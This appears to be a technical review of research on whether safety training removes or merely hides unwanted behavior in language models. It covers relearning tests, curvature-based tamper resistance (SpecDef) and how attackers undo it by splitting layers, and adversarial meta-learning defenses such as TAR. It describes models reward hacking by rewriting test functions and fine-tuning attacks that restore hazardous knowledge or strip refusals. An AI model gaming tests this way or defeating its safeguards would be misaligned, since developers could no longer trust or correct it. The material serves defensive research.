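# Training that slows relearning without removing the behavior

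## Removal, suppression and obstruction

When a language model learns an unwanted behavior in training, developers usually train it further to stop that behavior. The further training may remove whatever produced the behavior, or it may only suppress the behavior. To tell which happened, researchers commonly use a relearning test, in which they train the corrected model on the unwanted behavior again and count the steps until it returns. Some training methods make this test unreliable because they leave intact what produces the behavior but change the model so that relearning is slow or fails. One name for this condition is obstruction. Researchers more often use the terms tamper resistance, immunization or convergence-rate control, which apply to slow relearning whatever its cause.

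### A model that stopped cheating

Reward hacking is getting a high score in training without doing the task the score is meant to measure. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) produced it in small language models by training them on programming problems and letting them edit the test function. After 200 training steps, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, cheated on 99.9% of held-out problems. The method it eventually used was to replace the checks with print statements, which always pass.

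Suppose a developer takes such a model, trains it further on honest solutions, and sees the cheating stop. Is it gone, or hidden?

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) reports experiments close to this situation on two models. The first learned to cheat from 605 written demonstrations mixed with as many harmless examples. It scored 63.5 on a cheating scale from 0 to 100, compared with 20.9 before this training. Replacing a quarter of the demonstrations with honest answers before training lowered the score by 21 points. The second model had already learned to give bad medical advice and had become broadly misaligned as a result. A judge model rated 28.5% of its coherent answers to general questions as misaligned, and 107 further training steps on corrected answers reduced this to 2.4%. Epifano left open whether the further training removed the tendency or only suppressed it.

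A pause in a behavior is weak evidence that the behavior has been removed. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in the first ten steps and mostly failed. They then solved tasks honestly until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. The run included no corrective training, so the reward alone drove both changes. Someone who checked the models only at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that the cheating was gone for good.

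### What a training step does

A language model is a fixed program with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on some example. For text prediction, it is large when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A training step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

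θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. If η is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, the steps overshoot and the model stops working. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. The formula above is gradient descent, the simplest optimizer. Adam and its variant AdamW, which are common choices for language models, also rescale each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

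Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the wanted output, and the loss falls as the model learns to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The data, loss, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and number of steps make up the fine-tuning procedure, and the results depend heavily on it.

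Unlearning is training meant to take specific knowledge or skill out of a model. Its simplest form uses two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and minimizes

L = −L_forget + L_retain

so that the model gets worse at predicting the first set while staying good at the second.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for unlearning, WMDP-Bio, which is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its questions have four choices, so guessing yields 25%. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, the questions cover precursors to it and closely related topics, in areas such as viral vectors and reverse genetics. The paper's unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, but lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

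### The relearning test

Those scores look like removal, and two further checks supported this. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, and these recovered the answers at barely better than chance. An automated search for jailbreak prompts also failed on a sample question, even after 2,500 steps. But Li and colleagues reported that the method does not stop someone with the weights from training the knowledge back in.

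A model that has never been trained on a subject needs a lot of text to learn it. So if ten training steps on a few dozen passages restore answers that the passages do not contain, the model never lost those answers. The training data need not even concern the subject. Rupa and Andy (2026) note in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* that harmless fine-tuning can bring back content that had seemed unlearned.

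Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a relearning test can distinguish models whose outputs are nearly identical. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a second model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the fine-tuned model recovered its Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained only to copy the English-only model's outputs, learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model.

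The twin also provides a baseline for the step count, which is the number of steps that a model with no trace of the knowledge would need. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models at a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance*, training them from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues note that safeguards added after training consistently fail within several hundred steps or fewer.

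Results like these made the relearning test a routine measure of unlearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for instance, rates an unlearning method by how WMDP-Bio accuracy rises with the number of relearning epochs and samples. Accuracy that returns far faster than the baseline shows that the model kept the knowledge, but a slow return can have causes other than missing knowledge.

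### Two questions

Removal, suppression and obstruction differ in whether the model still contains what produces the behavior and whether ordinary fine-tuning quickly restores it. Ordinary fine-tuning here means training on examples of the behavior with a standard optimizer at a usual learning rate.

| | Still holds what produces the behavior? | Ordinary fine-tuning brings it back fast? |
|---|---|---|
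| Removal | No | No |
| Suppression | Yes | Yes |
| Obstruction | Yes | No |

Removal eliminates what produces the behavior, so the model would have to learn the behavior much as a model that never had it would. Suppression stops the behavior from showing but leaves what produces it in place, and ordinary fine-tuning quickly brings the behavior back. Obstruction also leaves what produces the behavior in place, but changes the model so that some fine-tuning procedures bring the behavior back slowly or not at all.

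Let n(M, P) be the number of steps model M needs under procedure P before it shows the behavior, and let M₀ be a comparable model that never had the behavior. If the behavior is suppressed, n(M, P) is far below n(M₀, P) under ordinary procedures. If it has been removed, the two numbers are close under every procedure. If relearning is obstructed, n(M, P) is near or above n(M₀, P) under some procedures, but far below it under another procedure or after a weight edit that removes the obstruction. A tester who finds neither such a procedure nor such an edit will mistake obstruction for removal.

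Removal, suppression and obstruction resemble three reasons a pianist might be unable to play a sonata. A pianist who has forgotten the piece entirely must learn it note by note, like any newcomer. One who hasn't played it for years can recover it in an evening of practice. One with a hand in a cast still knows the piece, but an evening of practice doesn't help. Measuring only hours of practice therefore doesn't distinguish the pianist who forgot the piece from the one with the cast.

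The simplest machine example comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which placed a small trainable part on top of a frozen language model and released it at fourteen internal scalings, all with bit-identical outputs. For any scaling s above zero, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.1 is exactly equivalent to fine-tuning the unscaled version at 0.1s². At a scaling of one tenth, the effective learning rate is therefore 0.001. The two versions contain the same knowledge, since they compute the same function, but they relearn at different speeds.

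*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had brought down to 20.4% on WMDP-Bio. Ordinary fine-tuning took it back above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate, so unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues then applied their own method, SpecDef, which multiplies some of the numbers inside a few layers by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the multiplication. This changed benchmark scores by at most a point. With a factor of 10,000, the same fine-tuning runs wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate, and its WMDP-Bio score stayed below chance. They also showed that an attacker who knows the method can undo it by splitting the altered layers into several milder ones. Once there are enough of them, the WMDP-Bio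 score recovers within a few steps, so the knowledge was still in the model.

Rosati and colleagues also ran their test on one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had never seen the material. At the highest learning rate, it reached 61.8% after about 126 steps. That is far fewer than 10,000, so no step count should be read as a property of the model alone. The SpecDef model, which held the material, did not regain the score. Ranking the two by relearning resistance would therefore put obstruction ahead of removal, and a measure with that flaw is open to gaming.

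The problem also occurs outside models that researchers built to demonstrate it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defenses against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them by letting the same attack run for three epochs. One defense kept harmfulness low on one model. In most cases the resistance did not last, as one would expect if a defense delays the training but leaves the capability in place.

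Removal comes in degrees. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' test started at 40.8% on WMDP-Bio, well above guessing. Filtered models can also use dangerous information when someone puts it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues vary the degree of removal by mixing a suppressed model's weights with random noise in a chosen proportion, then retraining the damaged model to copy its earlier outputs. The old capability comes back easily after a little noise, while the maximum amount effectively produces a new model. The point at which suppression becomes removal is partly a matter of convention. Recognizing obstruction requires only the clear cases at either end, a model that never trained on the material and one that recovers it in a few dozen steps.

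### From hazardous knowledge to reward hacking

Most relearning experiments concern hazardous knowledge, as above, or refusals, a model's trained habit of declining harmful requests. There is much less evidence on reward hacking. Part of the logic still applies, because a training step uses the same arithmetic whatever the data teach. For example, a scaling that cuts the effective learning rate a hundredfold does so whether the data teach virology or test-rewriting.

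The baseline carries over less well to reward hacking. A few dozen examples cannot teach a model virology, so a fast return of that knowledge is strong evidence that some of it remained. But a competent coding model can work out on its own how to rewrite a test function. Wu and Tang's models tried this from the first step without being prompted to, and Epifano's starting model already scored 20.9 on the cheating scale before it saw a demonstration. A model with no history of cheating may therefore start quickly, and the table above omits this case, in which the behavior appears fast although nothing of it remained. For reward hacking, quick relearning proves little unless the tester has also run the test on a comparable model that never learned to cheat.

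It is also harder to say what would have to be removed for cheating than for hazardous knowledge. With hazardous knowledge, the behavior comes from a body of facts. Cheating comes partly from skills that developers want to keep, such as reading tests and editing files, and partly from a tendency to misuse them. Removing cheating can only sensibly mean removing that tendency.

Reinforcement learning, where reward hacking usually arises, strengthens only what the model tries. If corrective training has made attempts at cheating very rare, a reinforcement learning run may go on for a long time without producing one to reward, while training on a handful of written demonstrations might restore the cheating almost at once. The corrective training would then seem to have worked well in the first relearning test and hardly at all in the second.

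## Why two models with the same knowledge can relearn at different speeds

A relearning test counts training steps, and optimization theory has a formula for how many steps are enough. The formula has no term for what the model knows, only for the distance from the starting weights to weights that do the task, the curvature of the loss, and the precision at which training can stop. A model that still holds unlearned material usually starts close to the target weights, so fast relearning suggests that the material was suppressed rather than removed. But a developer can slow relearning by raising the curvature, without changing what the model knows or any answer it gives.

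### Distance, curvature and learning rate

Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Where it is high, a gradient computed at one point is soon wrong, so a long step overshoots. Let K be the highest curvature that training can meet, so that moving the weights by some distance never changes the gradient by more than K times that distance. (Textbooks write L for this constant, but here L already stands for the loss.)

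With a single weight x and the loss ½Kx², the gradient is Kx, and one step of gradient descent gives

x_new = (1 − ηK) x_old

At a learning rate η of 1/K, the weight reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/K and 2/K, it overshoots the minimum but ends closer with each step. Above 2/K, each step ends farther away and the run diverges, so K limits how high the learning rate can be.

Rosati and colleagues build their theory on the standard result for gradient descent. At a learning rate of 1/K, each step lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2K. All these reductions together cannot exceed the gap between the starting loss and the minimum, and that gap is at most ½K‖θ₀ − θ*‖², where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* the target. So the gradient cannot stay large for long. After k steps, the smallest gradient so far has a length of at most K‖θ₀ − θ*‖/√k. Setting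 this equal to a tolerance ε gives

k = (K ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

Doubling the curvature quadruples this number, and so does doubling the distance. The result guarantees that k steps are enough, but it does not prove that fewer would fail. High curvature therefore removes a guarantee of speed, but only an experiment can show whether it slows training. Better algorithms depend less on curvature, but they still depend on it. For bowl-shaped losses, Nesterov's accelerated method has the best guarantee of any method that uses gradients alone, and its step count still grows with the square root of K.

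Someone who wants to slow relearning could also try to trap the model in a bad local minimum or move its weights far from the target. Rosati and colleagues consider both unpromising, which leaves curvature as the remaining option. Bad minima are rare in large networks and very hard to find, and noise in training can move the weights out of them. A pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push it away did not work well.

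### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 1, and its loss is ½(a² + b²). The minimum is at zero and the curvature is 1 in both directions. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies both weights by 0.9, so their distance from the minimum halves in about 7 steps.

Now suppose the model stores u instead of a, where a = 100u. The starting value of u is 0.01, and the model computes exactly what it computed before. In terms of u and b, the loss is ½(10,000u² + b²), so the curvature in u is 10,000. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, the first step takes u from 0.01 to −9.99. That puts a at −999 and raises the loss from 1 to about 499,000. The second step takes a to nearly a million.

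The learning rate must fall below 0.0002 to keep the run stable, and 0.0001 is the natural choice. At that rate, u reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only one part in ten thousand per step and needs about 6,900 steps to halve. Although b was not rescaled, it slows down because it shares a learning rate with u.

Undoing the rescaling and training a again restores the speed. So does dividing each gradient by its own curvature, which turns 10,000u into u, so that at a learning rate of 0.1 both weights again shrink by a tenth per step. The formula overstates the slowdown. K times the distance rises from about 1.4 to 10,000, so at a fixed tolerance the number of steps it guarantees to be enough grows fifty-million-fold, while the measured halving time grows about a thousandfold.

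Uneven curvature causes the slowdown here. If the developer had rescaled b by 100 as well, the curvature would be 10,000 in every direction, and a learning rate of 0.00001 would again halve the error in 7 steps. A tester who tried several rates would find it. The scaled attachment from the previous section can be overcome in the same way, since raising the learning rate a hundredfold exactly cancels its scaling of one tenth. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows more generally that a linear change of parameters can set the sum of the curvatures to any value while keeping their relative sizes fixed. When the relative sizes change, as they do with a = 100u, no single learning rate suits every weight.

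Theorists knew about such rescalings before anyone proposed them as a safeguard. They were studying whether models that end training in a flat region of the loss do better on new data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) objected that a change of parameters can make any minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat without changing the function. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) demonstrated this on a two-layer network, where rescaling changed the curvatures but not the predictions. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) reports that rescaling models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, changed their sharpness while the gap between their training and test accuracy stayed the same.

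*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) describes the consequence for training. Rescaling changes the gradient but not the loss, and a suitable rescaling can give any nonzero gradient any size and direction. Rescaling can therefore affect every method that trains by following gradients.

### From two weights to a language model

A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and σ₁ denotes the largest. The main theorem of Rosati and colleagues ties them to curvature:

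σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(B) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest singular value is the sharpest curvature at that point, and K is at least as large. W is one of the model's weight matrices. A and B contain the terms that surround W in some block of H, such as the input data and the slopes of the activation functions, and each contributes one singular value to the bound. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how closely the directions that A and B stretch align with the direction that W stretches most. With everything else fixed, a tenfold increase in σ₁(W) raises this lower bound on the curvature tenfold.

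A chain of three single weights, with output f = w₃ · w₂ · w₁ · x, shows why. The derivative of f with respect to w₁ is w₃w₂x, which changes at the rate w₂x as w₃ changes. For a given input x, the middle weight w₂ therefore sets the curvature between w₁ and w₃.

The theorem holds under three conditions:

- Some block of the Hessian must have the product form A·W·B. Rosati and colleagues derive such blocks for plain feed-forward, convolutional and attention layers. Linear regression has none, because its Hessian contains only the data.
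- The model must still be far from fitting the new data. Part of the loss's curvature grows with how wrong the outputs are, and the theorem controls only that part. Near the end of training the remainder can dominate.
- The directions must line up. If one of the angles reaches 90 degrees, its cosine is zero and the floor disappears. This happens easily with matrices that flatten some directions entirely.

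The inequality held in every test on tiny networks, four units wide, with 30 random starts per setting. In a plain network with σ₁(W) at 5,000, the lower bound on curvature averaged about 1,470 and the measured curvature about 3,520. Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large language model, so at that scale the evidence has to come from training runs.

### SpecDef, step by step

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, applies the theorem to a finished model without training it:

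1. Choose a few weight matrices. In the main language-model experiments, these were five at random from the types that worked best.
2. Split each one into a rotation, a list of singular values and another rotation, which is always possible.
3. Multiply the 25 largest singular values by a factor such as 10,000 and reassemble the matrix.
4. Insert a new linear layer directly after it that shrinks the same 25 directions by the same factor.

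Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1. SpecDef turns these into 30,000 and 1, and the inserted layer multiplies them by 1/10,000 and 1, restoring the original 3 and 1. Apart from rounding errors, the outputs do not change. On ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, the procedure takes less than 15 seconds.

In the chain of single weights, the output is now f = w₃ · c · w₂ · w₁ · x, where w₂ is 10,000 times as large as before and the inserted weight c is 1/10,000. The curvature between w₁ and w₃ is c·w₂·x, which is unchanged because the inflation and compensation cancel. The curvature between w₁ and c is w₃·w₂·x, which is 10,000 times as large as it would be without the inflation. This matters for the paper's argument because its written proof uses w₁ and w₃, while its numerical check uses a pair that includes the inserted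 layer, where the curvature did rise.

The protection is weak against someone who understands it. Multiplying the inserted layer back into its neighbor restores the original matrix without any training. Freezing the altered layers and training only the others should also get around it, at least in exact arithmetic, because the output depends on those other weights just as it did before. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker could merge the layers. They did not try to hide the change, because they had found a more general attack that would also defeat a hidden version.

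### What fine-tuning did to the altered models

Even a factor of a billion changed no benchmark score by more than a point, but a factor of 10,000 made the fine-tuning runs from the previous section diverge within about ten steps. Those runs had earlier brought the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B back above 60% on WMDP-Bio.

Rosati and colleagues counted a run as diverged, and stopped it, when the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. They treated divergence as a success for the defense because an attacker wants a working model. They measured every ten steps, so the lowest count a run could get was ten. Training wrecked the model before the score could rise, so the result does not show that knowledge returned slowly.

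These runs used learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁵. Below 10⁻⁶, even models without SpecDef failed to reach the target in the 510 steps allowed, so Rosati and colleagues treat 10⁻⁶ as the lowest useful rate. SpecDef works by pushing the highest stable rate below that minimum. The minimum depends partly on the step limit, however, and an attacker could train for longer.

Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which earlier work had erased Van Gogh's style, then tried to train the style back in. With a factor of 10,000, the defense held at learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and above but failed at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, where the images came out about as close to the Van Gogh references as those of an undefended model. A factor of a million also blocked relearning at the two lower rates. This matches a = 100u, where a lower rate makes training stable again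 until a larger factor makes it unstable at that rate too.

The necessary factor varied with the task. When Llama was fine-tuned on harmful questions with harmful answers to remove its refusals, a factor of 10,000 left some runs intact at most learning rates, and only a factor of a million broke every run. On GPT-OSS-20B, 10,000 was enough but 1,000 was not. Those runs used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only small matrices added to chosen layers.

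The most informative control used a Llama-3-8B that had not undergone unlearning and scored about 51% on held-out WMDP-Bio questions at the start. Without SpecDef, it passed 60% in roughly 16 to 93 steps. With SpecDef at a factor of 10,000, every run diverged, on average within 10 to 16 steps. The model already knew the material, so missing knowledge cannot explain the resistance.

### Optimizers that estimate curvature

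Dividing by curvature fixed the two-weight example, so an optimizer that does this might also defeat SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues tried three optimizers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and rescale its step accordingly. Muon evens out the singular values of each matrix's update, keeping only the update's singular directions.

Every Sophia run diverged at a factor of only 1,000. Some AdaHessian runs avoided divergence at 1,000, but none did at 10,000. Muon did best, with no runs diverging at 1,000. At that factor and its highest learning rate, it reached the target in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 on the model without SpecDef. Most Muon runs diverged at 10,000, and all of them did at 100,000, within 13 to 23 steps on average.

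The chain of weights suggests why estimating curvature for each weight separately is not enough. In the two-weight example, only u had high curvature. In the chain, the high curvature is between w₁ and c, in an off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, and Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the diagonal. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a network small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian, where SpecDef's largest effects were off the diagonal. Muon evens out the update but does not change the curvature of the loss, so a large enough factor still makes its steps overshoot.

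They also tested methods that use more of the Hessian, on a toy problem of sorting 200 points into two interlocking spirals. After SpecDef, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.6% with KFAC, which approximates curvature layer by layer, and from 80.6% to 64.8% with plain Adam. Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, scored about 62% both before and after, so its failure after SpecDef is weak evidence that SpecDef blocks it. They argue that Newton's method needs the curvature to stay roughly constant from one step to the next, and that SpecDef can make it change faster. They prove this only under extra conditions, and their lower bound can be uninformative when some matrices map a direction to zero. The claim that SpecDef defeats curvature-aware training is therefore best limited to the optimizers they tried.

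### Undoing it with more layers

Rosati and colleagues then prove a limit on their own method. The first part of the result is that curvature can grow without bound only through the weights. They assume a feed-forward network, bounded inputs, and activation functions whose first and second derivatives stay around one or below, which is approximately true of the usual choices. Each block of the Hessian is then built from inputs, activation slopes and weight matrices, and of these only the weights are unbounded.

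An attacker can spread a large singular value created by a defender across extra layers. If a matrix's largest singular value is M, the attacker can replace the matrix with k consecutive matrices that have the same product and whose largest singular values are M^(1/k). One extra layer turns a value of 10,000 into two of 100, and three extra layers turn it into four of 10. Doing this throughout a network with n weight matrices takes at most (k − 1)·n extra layers. A companion result is that lowering the singular values also lowers an upper bound on the curvature, provided the Hessian's blocks have the product form and the attacker splits enough layers.

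Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to recover after this, but it did on the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B. Rosati and colleagues altered one layer, fixed the learning rate at 3×10⁻⁵, and counted the steps the model needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio. Without SpecDef, it took 80 steps. In the table, the number in brackets is the share of the factor that each matrix carries after the split.

| Extra layers | Factor 100,000 | Factor 1,000,000 | Factor 1,000,000,000 |
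|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged (100,000) | diverged (1,000,000) | diverged (1,000,000,000) |
| 1 | 130 steps (316) | diverged (1,000) | diverged (31,600) |
| 2 | 80 steps (46) | 100 steps (100) | diverged (1,000) |
| 3 | 30 steps (18) | 30 steps (32) | 30 steps (178) |

Every run with a share of 316 or less succeeded, and every run with a share of 1,000 or more failed. So the attacker has to add layers until each share falls below some value between 316 and 1,000. If the defender multiplies the factor by another thousand, the attacker needs only one or two more layers, because the number of layers needed grows with the logarithm of the factor.

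The attack takes more computing resources when the defender has altered every layer, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply. On SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, Rosati and colleagues had to make the altered network about 4 times larger to undo a factor of 100,000 and about 10 times larger for 10 million. The average training step went from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The larger network and slower training would inconvenience a hobbyist but wouldn't stop a well-funded group. Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for settings without a determined attacker.

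The theorem establishes the limit for defenses that raise curvature through the weights, but its scope beyond those is less clear than they suggest in places. They write that it covers any safeguard that works by maximizing the time to convergence. Their measurements show, though, that earlier defenses left the singular values of the weights roughly unchanged, and they grant that their framework does not rule out such methods as a class.

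### The same answers and opposite results

Unlike a large factor, a small one speeds up relearning. When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with a factor of only 10 to twenty layers of an ordinary Llama-3-8B, the model reached the WMDP-Bio target in 20 steps, compared with 100 for the unmodified model. The same small factor also undid much of the resistance of several earlier defenses. The Adam optimizer explains most of this, because it moves each weight by roughly the learning rate whatever the size of the gradient. If a weight has ten times its former influence on the output, the same move changes the output ten times as much, so training goes faster as long as the steps do not overshoot.

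The three copies of Llama-3-8B had the same knowledge and gave practically the same answers, but they responded differently to relearning. The untouched copy relearned in 100 steps, the mildly inflated copy took 20, and the strongly inflated copy broke down almost immediately. Comparing only their answers would not reveal these differences, and a tester who measured only resistance to relearning would wrongly conclude that the strongly inflated copy had lost the most knowledge.

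## Training a model against simulated fine-tuning

SpecDef changes a finished model in seconds, without training. A developer can also train a model to resist relearning. At each training step, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model on the unwanted behavior, measures how much of the behavior the model learned, and adjusts the weights so that it learns less in the next simulation. Researchers call this adversarial meta-learning. Ordinary meta-learning trains a model to learn new tasks quickly, while the adversarial version trains it to learn one chosen task slowly.

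### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed the approach for models whose weights anyone can download. They wanted to raise the cost of misuse until an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the published model instead of from random weights. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, they defined the gain as

gain = best score from the published weights − best score from random weights

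where "best" ranges over every fine-tuning procedure the attacker can afford to try. A gain of zero or less means that the published weights save the attacker no data.

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), has a structure that later methods share:

1. Copy the weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the unwanted task for T steps. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how well the copy now does the unwanted task, on fresh examples.
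4. Work out how to change the original weights so that the copy would have done worse.
5. Work out how to change the original weights so that the model stays good at ordinary tasks.
6. Apply both changes to the original, throw the copy away, and start again. This repetition is the outer loop.

(The papers write K for the number of inner steps, but here K already stands for curvature.) As a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

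λ · L_block(w_T) + L_retain(θ)

where w₀ = θ and w_{t+1} = w_t − α ∇L_attack(w_t)

Here w_t is the copy after t steps, α is the simulated attacker's learning rate, and λ sets the weight of blocking relative to ordinary ability. L_block is low when the fine-tuned copy is bad at the unwanted task. MLAC uses the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, averaged over the run.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with a dataset of short professional biographies. They wanted the model to still identify each person's profession but be hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a randomly initialized model learned the gender task to over 90% accuracy from ten examples. With only two labels, maximizing the attacker's loss can teach a model to always give the wrong label, which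 reveals the right one. They therefore let the simulated attacker readjust the model's final outputs before measuring the attacker's loss.

After 50,000 outer steps, they attacked the model with a search over 50 fine-tuning runs that varied the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers. At every dataset size, the model identified gender about as badly as a randomly initialized one, but it could still name professions. An older method, which strips gender information from the model's internal activations without simulating fine-tuning, made no difference after the attacker fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps during training was enough to protect against test runs of up to 1,000 steps.

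Matching a random model under a 50-run search nearly meets the criterion for removal. But Henderson and colleagues describe their method inconsistently. They say it aims to eliminate useful information about the harmful task, which would be removal. They also say it moves the model to a poor local optimum or saddle point for that task, which training struggles to leave, and that would be obstruction. They add that an attacker could escape by resetting parts of the network, but would lose some of the benefit of pretraining. Their experiment limited the attacker's data and left the attacker's use of compute for later work, so it does not show which description fits.

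### Skipping the derivatives of the inner loop

Step 4 is the expensive one. The developer knows the gradient of L_block at the end of the simulated run, but has to change the weights at its start. By the chain rule, the exact gradient at the start is

(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁) … (I − αH_{T−1}) ∇L_block(w_T)

where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step t. Each factor describes how one training step passes on a small change in the weights. To compute the product, the developer has to work back through every step of the simulated run, which is feasible for BERT-tiny but very costly for a model with billions of weights.

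The usual shortcut is the first-order approximation, which drops the whole product. The developer takes the gradient at the end of the run and uses it, unchanged, to update the starting weights. This treats the attack as if it added the same displacement to the weights from any starting point.

The error in the first-order approximation can be large even for a model with one weight. Suppose the unwanted behavior occurs at w = 1 and the attacker's loss is ½K(w − 1)². Each attack step with learning rate α then multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − αK. If αK is 0.1 and the attack lasts 64 steps, moving the starting weight by one unit moves the final weight by 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.0012 units. The first-order approximation assumes that the final weight also moves by one unit, so it overstates the effect by a factor of about 850.

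With one weight, the approximate gradient at least has the right sign. With many weights, fine-tuning quickly undoes changes in high-curvature directions and leaves changes in flat directions almost intact. The exact gradient favors the changes that last, while the approximation treats both kinds alike.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that if the simulated attacker uses plain gradient descent and αK is below 1, the error is at most (1 − αK)^(−T) − 1 times the size of the exact gradient. The one-weight example reaches this bound. For very small steps, the bound is about αKT, so it grows with the length of the run, the curvature and the learning rate. The approximate update reliably lowers the target loss only if the error is smaller than the exact gradient. For a 64-step run, the bound guarantees this only when αK is below about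 0.011. No such guarantee covers the published methods for large models, because they simulate attackers who use AdamW, so the evidence for those methods is experimental.

### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion weights. Its method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), uses the first-order approximation throughout.

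Training starts with a safeguard that need not resist fine-tuning. To block hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn its internal activations on hazardous text into random vectors, one fixed vector for each token. To protect refusals, they started from Llama's existing refusal training.

The adversarial phase follows, with 750 outer steps for knowledge and 100 for refusals. At each outer step, TAR simulates fine-tuning runs of 64 steps. For biosecurity, the developers drew these runs from six attacks, which combined three data mixtures with two learning rates, 2×10⁻⁵ and 4×10⁻⁵. All six used AdamW and trained every weight. Simulating many separate runs would take too much compute, so TAR treats the intermediate points of a single run as the ends of shorter runs.

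The choice of L_block mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues used the reversed attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but was low later in the run, so the attack still worked. A large early spike can raise the average loss over the run without stopping the attack. For hazardous knowledge, they therefore switched to entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. The developer trains the original weights so that, after the attack, the copy's predictions on hazardous text are as close as possible to blind guesses. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

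For refusals, L_block is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. It is low when the attacked copy favors a refusal over a harmful answer to the same prompt more strongly than a reference model does. The second loss, L_retain, combines an ordinary text-prediction loss with a penalty that keeps the model's activations on harmless text close to their earlier values.

### What TAR achieved

Tamirisa and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested the knowledge safeguards with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. Most ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as a simulated run. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each of the three parts of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing yields 25%. The last two rows show scores on a broad test of general knowledge that leaves out the subjects closest to the hazardous one.

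| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Li and colleagues' unlearning method, average after attacks | 64.9 | 46.0 | 42.2 |
| General knowledge, original model | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

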